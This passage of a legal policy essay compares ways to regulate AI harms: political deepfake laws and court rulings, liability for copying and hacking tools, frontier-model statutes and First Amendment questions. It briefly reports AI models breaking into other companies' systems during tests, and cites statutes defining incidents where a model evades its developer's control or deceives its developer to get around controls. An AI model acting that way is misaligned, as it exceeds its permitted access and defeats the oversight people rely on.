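1. Can people recognise the forbidden output on sight? An English jury can usually decide whether a picture is an indecent image of a child by looking at it, which makes an output rule practical. Nobody can see in a fake nude of an adult whether she agreed to it, so most laws on those images punish acts.
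2. Does the output have lawful uses? A ban on CSAM costs the public almost nothing, because few people outside policing and content moderation have a good reason to handle it.
3. Is the harm complete once the output exists? If it is, the law has a reason to punish making and keeping. If the harm depends on what someone does next, the law can often wait and punish that.
4. Can anyone undo the harm? Money or a correction sometimes can. Where neither helps, the case for acting early is stronger.
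5. Can the authorities find the user and punish them? Conduct rules achieve little otherwise.

No court applies these questions as a test, and the answers below are rough judgments.

| | CSAM | Fake intimate images of adults | Political deepfakes | Copying and hacking tools | Catastrophic misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable on sight? | Usually | The nudity is, the lack of consent is not | No, a viewer has to know what really happened | Rarely | Rarely |
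| Lawful uses? | Almost none | Yes, with consent | Many, including satire | Many | Very many |
| Harm complete once it exists? | Yes for real children, disputed for invented ones | Disputed until someone shares it | No, voters have to see it and believe it | No, someone has to copy or break in | No, but the next step may be the disaster |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Only partly | Partly, if there is time before the vote | Copying usually, hacking less often | No |
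| Can the authorities punish the user? | If the user shares it or police search a device | Often in a school, less often online | Often, since many makers publish openly | Sometimes, at high cost | Perhaps, but too late |

### Political deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted an AI-generated video in which Vice President Kamala Harris seemed to say things she never said. Kohls labelled it "PARODY", but Elon Musk shared it on X without mentioning the label, according to a court ruling quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). California passed two laws against political deepfakes in 2024, and Kohls challenged both.

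Assembly Bill 2839 let anyone who received "materially deceptive" audio or video of a candidate sue over it if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral chances. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ban applied for 120 days before an election. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The law restricted speech by topic and also by viewpoint, since a fake that flattered a candidate remained legal. Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied.

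California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud laws, which the First Amendment permits, but the judge found it much broader. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and only the person whose reputation the speaker damaged can sue for defamation. AB 2839 required only likely harm, and almost anyone could sue.

The state persuaded Mendez that it had a compelling interest, citing robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote. But it failed to show that nothing less restrictive would work. Mendez suggested that California could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference or intimidation, or false statements about when and where to vote. He also suggested letting only injured candidates sue. An expert for the state testified that deepfakes spread too fast to correct, while the challengers'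 expert pointed to fact-checking tools already in use, such as X's Community Notes.

AB 2839 allowed parody only with a disclaimer, which in some videos could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that requiring a label on a parody "would kill the joke".

The companion law, AB 2655, imposed a duty on providers. It would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez blocked it too, but on the ground that it conflicted with section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* page. Section 230 gives less protection to a company whose own model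 generated the video, because the company may count as one of the video's creators.

Hawaii made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional in January 2026, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), the legal scholar Clay Calvert welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire and called the law overly broad. The challengers' lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom report in *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free-Speech Law in Hawaii* that Hawaii agreed to settle in May.

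A dispute in Montana shows that even officials can find it hard to identify a political deepfake. Two Republican legislators complained about mailers with altered pictures of them, one shown waving a pride flag and wearing a button with pronouns (Drew, *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*). The state's regulator told KTVQ that he would dismiss the complaints because the mailers were satire and needed no disclaimer (*Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*). The committee behind the mailers continued its lawsuit over the state's AI law, and a federal judge ruled in its favour in September 2026 (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

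Minnesota's 2023 law is still enforceable, though no court has decided whether it is constitutional. A federal appeals court held in February 2026 that Kohls had no standing to challenge it, because he had labelled his fakes and the law covers only those a reasonable person would believe. A state legislator who sued with him had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X has brought a separate challenge, and the state replies that X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Fortune that he was "almost positive" the law would be struck down, and that criminal penalties give platforms a reason to remove "anything that might be a deepfake".

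Supporters of these laws argue that a fake released the night before a vote leaves no time for an answer, and that the election won't be rerun because voters saw it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Los Angeles Times, in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), that "counter speech is not an adequate remedy". This is a good reason for a narrow ban on last-minute lies about voting itself, but a much weaker one for a four-month ban on ridicule.

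Laws on sexual deepfakes will not necessarily fail in the same way. A political deepfake does harm by deceiving people, so a clear label removes most of the harm. A label does not help a woman whose colleagues are looking at a fake nude of her, which is why the DEFIANCE bill covers labeled forgeries too. A court can also decide whether she consented without judging whether the picture makes a fair point about her.

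Conduct rules had mixed results against Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules on disguising a caller's number, but a state jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

### Copying and hacking tools

For more than forty years, courts have been deciding when the maker of a useful machine is liable for what its buyers do with it. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people were using its video recorder to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as taping a programme to watch later. Selling it was therefore lawful, even though Sony knew some buyers would infringe copyright.

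*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited that protection. Grokster and a second company gave away file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films without permission. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable when users infringe. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a notorious file-sharing service, and had not tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court added that failing to filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

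The Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement. They argued that it kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas wrote that a provider is responsible only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. "Knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it" are not enough, he wrote, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have left open other grounds for liability, according to AIPLA's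 *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The *Cox* test of whether a service is "tailored to infringement" is close to the test in section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which asks whether a tool was "made or adapted for use" in creating CSAM. But the EU nudification ban makes companies liable for missing safeguards, and the court rejected that basis for liability in *Cox*. If US courts applied the *Cox* test to sexual images, the company behind a general-purpose chatbot like Grok would probably escape liability unless it had promoted the chatbot for making them.

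The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, says *Cox* may have implications for generative AI, but these are limited. The ruling interprets copyright law and does not stop a legislature from imposing a duty on providers. Cox, the internet provider, also only carried its customers' data, whereas an image generator produces the forbidden file itself, so a court might treat the generator's operator as the infringer.

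Leniency towards Cox is easier to defend because the loss was mostly money, and cutting off a connection punishes everyone in the household. Pursuing users instead is expensive, though. The US recording industry took legal action against roughly 35,000 people for file sharing between 2003 and 2008, then stopped.

Lawful use is a bigger problem with hacking tools, because security staff attack their own systems with the same programs criminals use. Liability under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 therefore depends mainly on the supplier's state of mind. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending someone to commit a hacking offence with it, or to supply one believing someone is likely to. Obtaining a tool in order to hack is also an offence, but just having one is not. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

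The word "likely" worried security researchers when the section came into force in 2008, because anyone who publishes a password cracker knows that some downloaders will misuse it. In response, the Crown Prosecution Service advised prosecutors to consider whether the developer made the tool primarily for crime, whether legitimate sellers offer it, and how widely people use it lawfully. Those factors would protect the developers of most general-purpose AI models.

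Under section 72, by contrast, a person who merely has a CSAM generator has to prove a defence. AI models that find software flaws have many honest uses, so a legislature that copied this approach for them would put the people who repair those flaws at risk of prosecution.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to identify the offender. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that under US hacking law a person does the "accessing", even if an agent carried it out. Mike Masnick writes in Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person. It could be the user who set the goal or the company that built the agent, and neither may have expected a break-in. Shortly before his article, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

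### Advanced general-purpose models

Laws in California, New York and the EU impose duties on the developers of the most powerful models before anyone has misused those models. None of these laws bans a model outright or lists forbidden outputs.

| | California, Senate Bill 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others |
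| Which companies have the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $500 million a year | Any provider of such a model |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | Register with the state; publish a safety framework and model reports | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
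| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

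The New York statute defines catastrophic risk by its consequences: death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of several ways listed in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

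These duties fall on providers and apply once a model is capable enough, whatever the developer intended. Computing power serves as a proxy for capability. A computing threshold is easy to check, but a more efficient developer can build an equally dangerous model with less computing power and stay below it.

California mostly lets each company write its own safety standard and then penalises it for breaking that standard. A cautious company therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The EU's rules require more, because a regulator can question whether a company's measures are good enough.

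Reporting duties can also start late. In New York, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The public may never see the reports. Bot Mutiny notes that they are exempt from the state's public records law. California's definition of an incident includes one earlier warning sign, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

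### Uses, models or companies?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour regulating uses. The title of their 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, sums up their case. Their main example is a persuasive email. Whether it is marketing or fraud depends on what the sender does with it, and the model that drafts it doesn't have that information. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive, such as spam filters, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this preference for "resilience" to AI policy as a whole.

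Laws on intimate images partly support the lessons, since those laws depend on consent. The Grok episode is evidence against them, because the fastest remedy was to change the product. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also needs a defence that works in time. An email filter can block a fraudulent message in milliseconds, but protecting people from a new pathogen takes far longer.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds that apply to models. They treat the computing power used in training as an "initial filter", not a measure of danger. Regulators can estimate it before training ends and outsiders can verify it, so regulators can use it to identify the few models that deserve closer testing. A purpose test like section 72's has no equivalent advantage, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

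Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate companies rather than individual models, for example companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year. A developer can keep a model under a threshold, or improve it later by giving it more computing power when it answers. Some dangers also come from a company's behaviour, such as poor security or careless use of an unreleased model, rather than from a released product. California and New York have adopted part of this idea by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

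In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj (2026) proposes using the courts instead, by holding companies liable for the harm their products cause. Liability would suit injuries where the victim can be identified and the defendant can pay damages.

Enforcement against nudification sites suggests a weakness in any rule aimed at large companies. Regulators could influence xAI, but most of the small, anonymous sites stayed online. The most powerful models today are mostly trained by large companies, but people and companies of any size may modify them after release.

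### Are outputs and weights speech?

In the US, a company can object to all of these proposals on First Amendment grounds. The lawyer Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that a model's output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would be worse because the government could then decide which answers an AI may give. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center shares the worry about officials controlling information. But in a panel discussion published by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), she said there was "no extreme answer", since only some of what developers do is expressive.

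Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. A federal judge in Florida let the case continue and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech.

The same dispute arose in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

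The closest appellate case concerns sexual images. In spring 2026 Minnesota's legislature almost unanimously passed its ban on nudification technology, with the same $500,000 maximum penalty as the 2025 bill. Liability is strict, so the state need not prove that the company acted knowingly or carelessly. xAI sued, and on 2 October a federal appeals court halted the law while the case continues, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the case could clarify what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can punish it.

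Strict liability has been a problem since *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book under a law that did not require the city to show he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that booksellers under such a law would sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. Over-cautious AI filters raise the same concern. A state that copied the EU's requirement of reasonable safeguards could answer that objection better than Minnesota can.

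Restrictions on model weights raise a separate question, and the closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. Weights fit the second ruling better, since they are billions of numbers that no one reads for their ideas. Rozenshtein, who expects courts to strike down Minnesota's election law on free speech grounds, wrote a 2024 essay titled *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. On that view, a state has more freedom to restrict the distribution of a dangerous model than to restrict a deceptive video.

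Disclosure laws can also be challenged, because the First Amendment limits the state's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), which Judge Mendez cited in *Kohls*, an appeals court blocked a requirement that platforms report how they moderate hate speech and extremism. An AI developer could make the same argument against a requirement to publish a safety framework. The state would answer that a framework describes how a company tests its product, whereas the blocked requirement made X reveal its opinions on controversial speech.

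### Where the comparison fails

Most of the rules on sexual images take effect only after some harm has happened, when police find an image or a victim reports one. That is painful for the victims, but legislators can learn from it. They saw what Grok produced in January 2026 and had a new EU ban in force by December. Legislators can't refine rules this way if the first serious failure kills thousands of people.

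Punishment also becomes a much weaker deterrent. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of paying damages does not make people careful enough if the harm exceeds what they own, or if they expect to escape a lawsuit. A terrorist who plans to die fits both conditions, and so might a small company whose model causes a billion dollars of damage. Fines under the frontier laws do little to help. California's maximum fine of $1 million is a thousandth of the minimum damage in the state's definition of a catastrophe, and at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue.

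An output rule is hard to write for dangerous knowledge, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 comes close to such a rule. It makes it a crime to possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The corresponding US law on weapons instructions requires proof that the speaker intended a crime or knew that the listener intended one. A model has no intention a court could recognise, so the US offence does not easily cover a chatbot's answer.

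If a model evades its developer's control, there may be no user to punish. A conduct rule can then apply only to the people who built or released the model, and the useful time to regulate them is before the release. The same timing applies to open-weight models in general, because their developers cannot recall them.

Like bans on wholly virtual images, rules for advanced models rest on predictions of harm. This is awkward for supporters of early intervention, because in *Free Speech Coalition* the Supreme Court refused to let the government punish people for a harm it could only predict. The frontier laws are easier to justify because they require companies to test, publish and report, which is a much lighter burden than prison for possessing an image, and because the harm they aim to prevent is far larger. Banning models would be harder to justify than requiring reports, and legislators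 would need better evidence of what the models can do.
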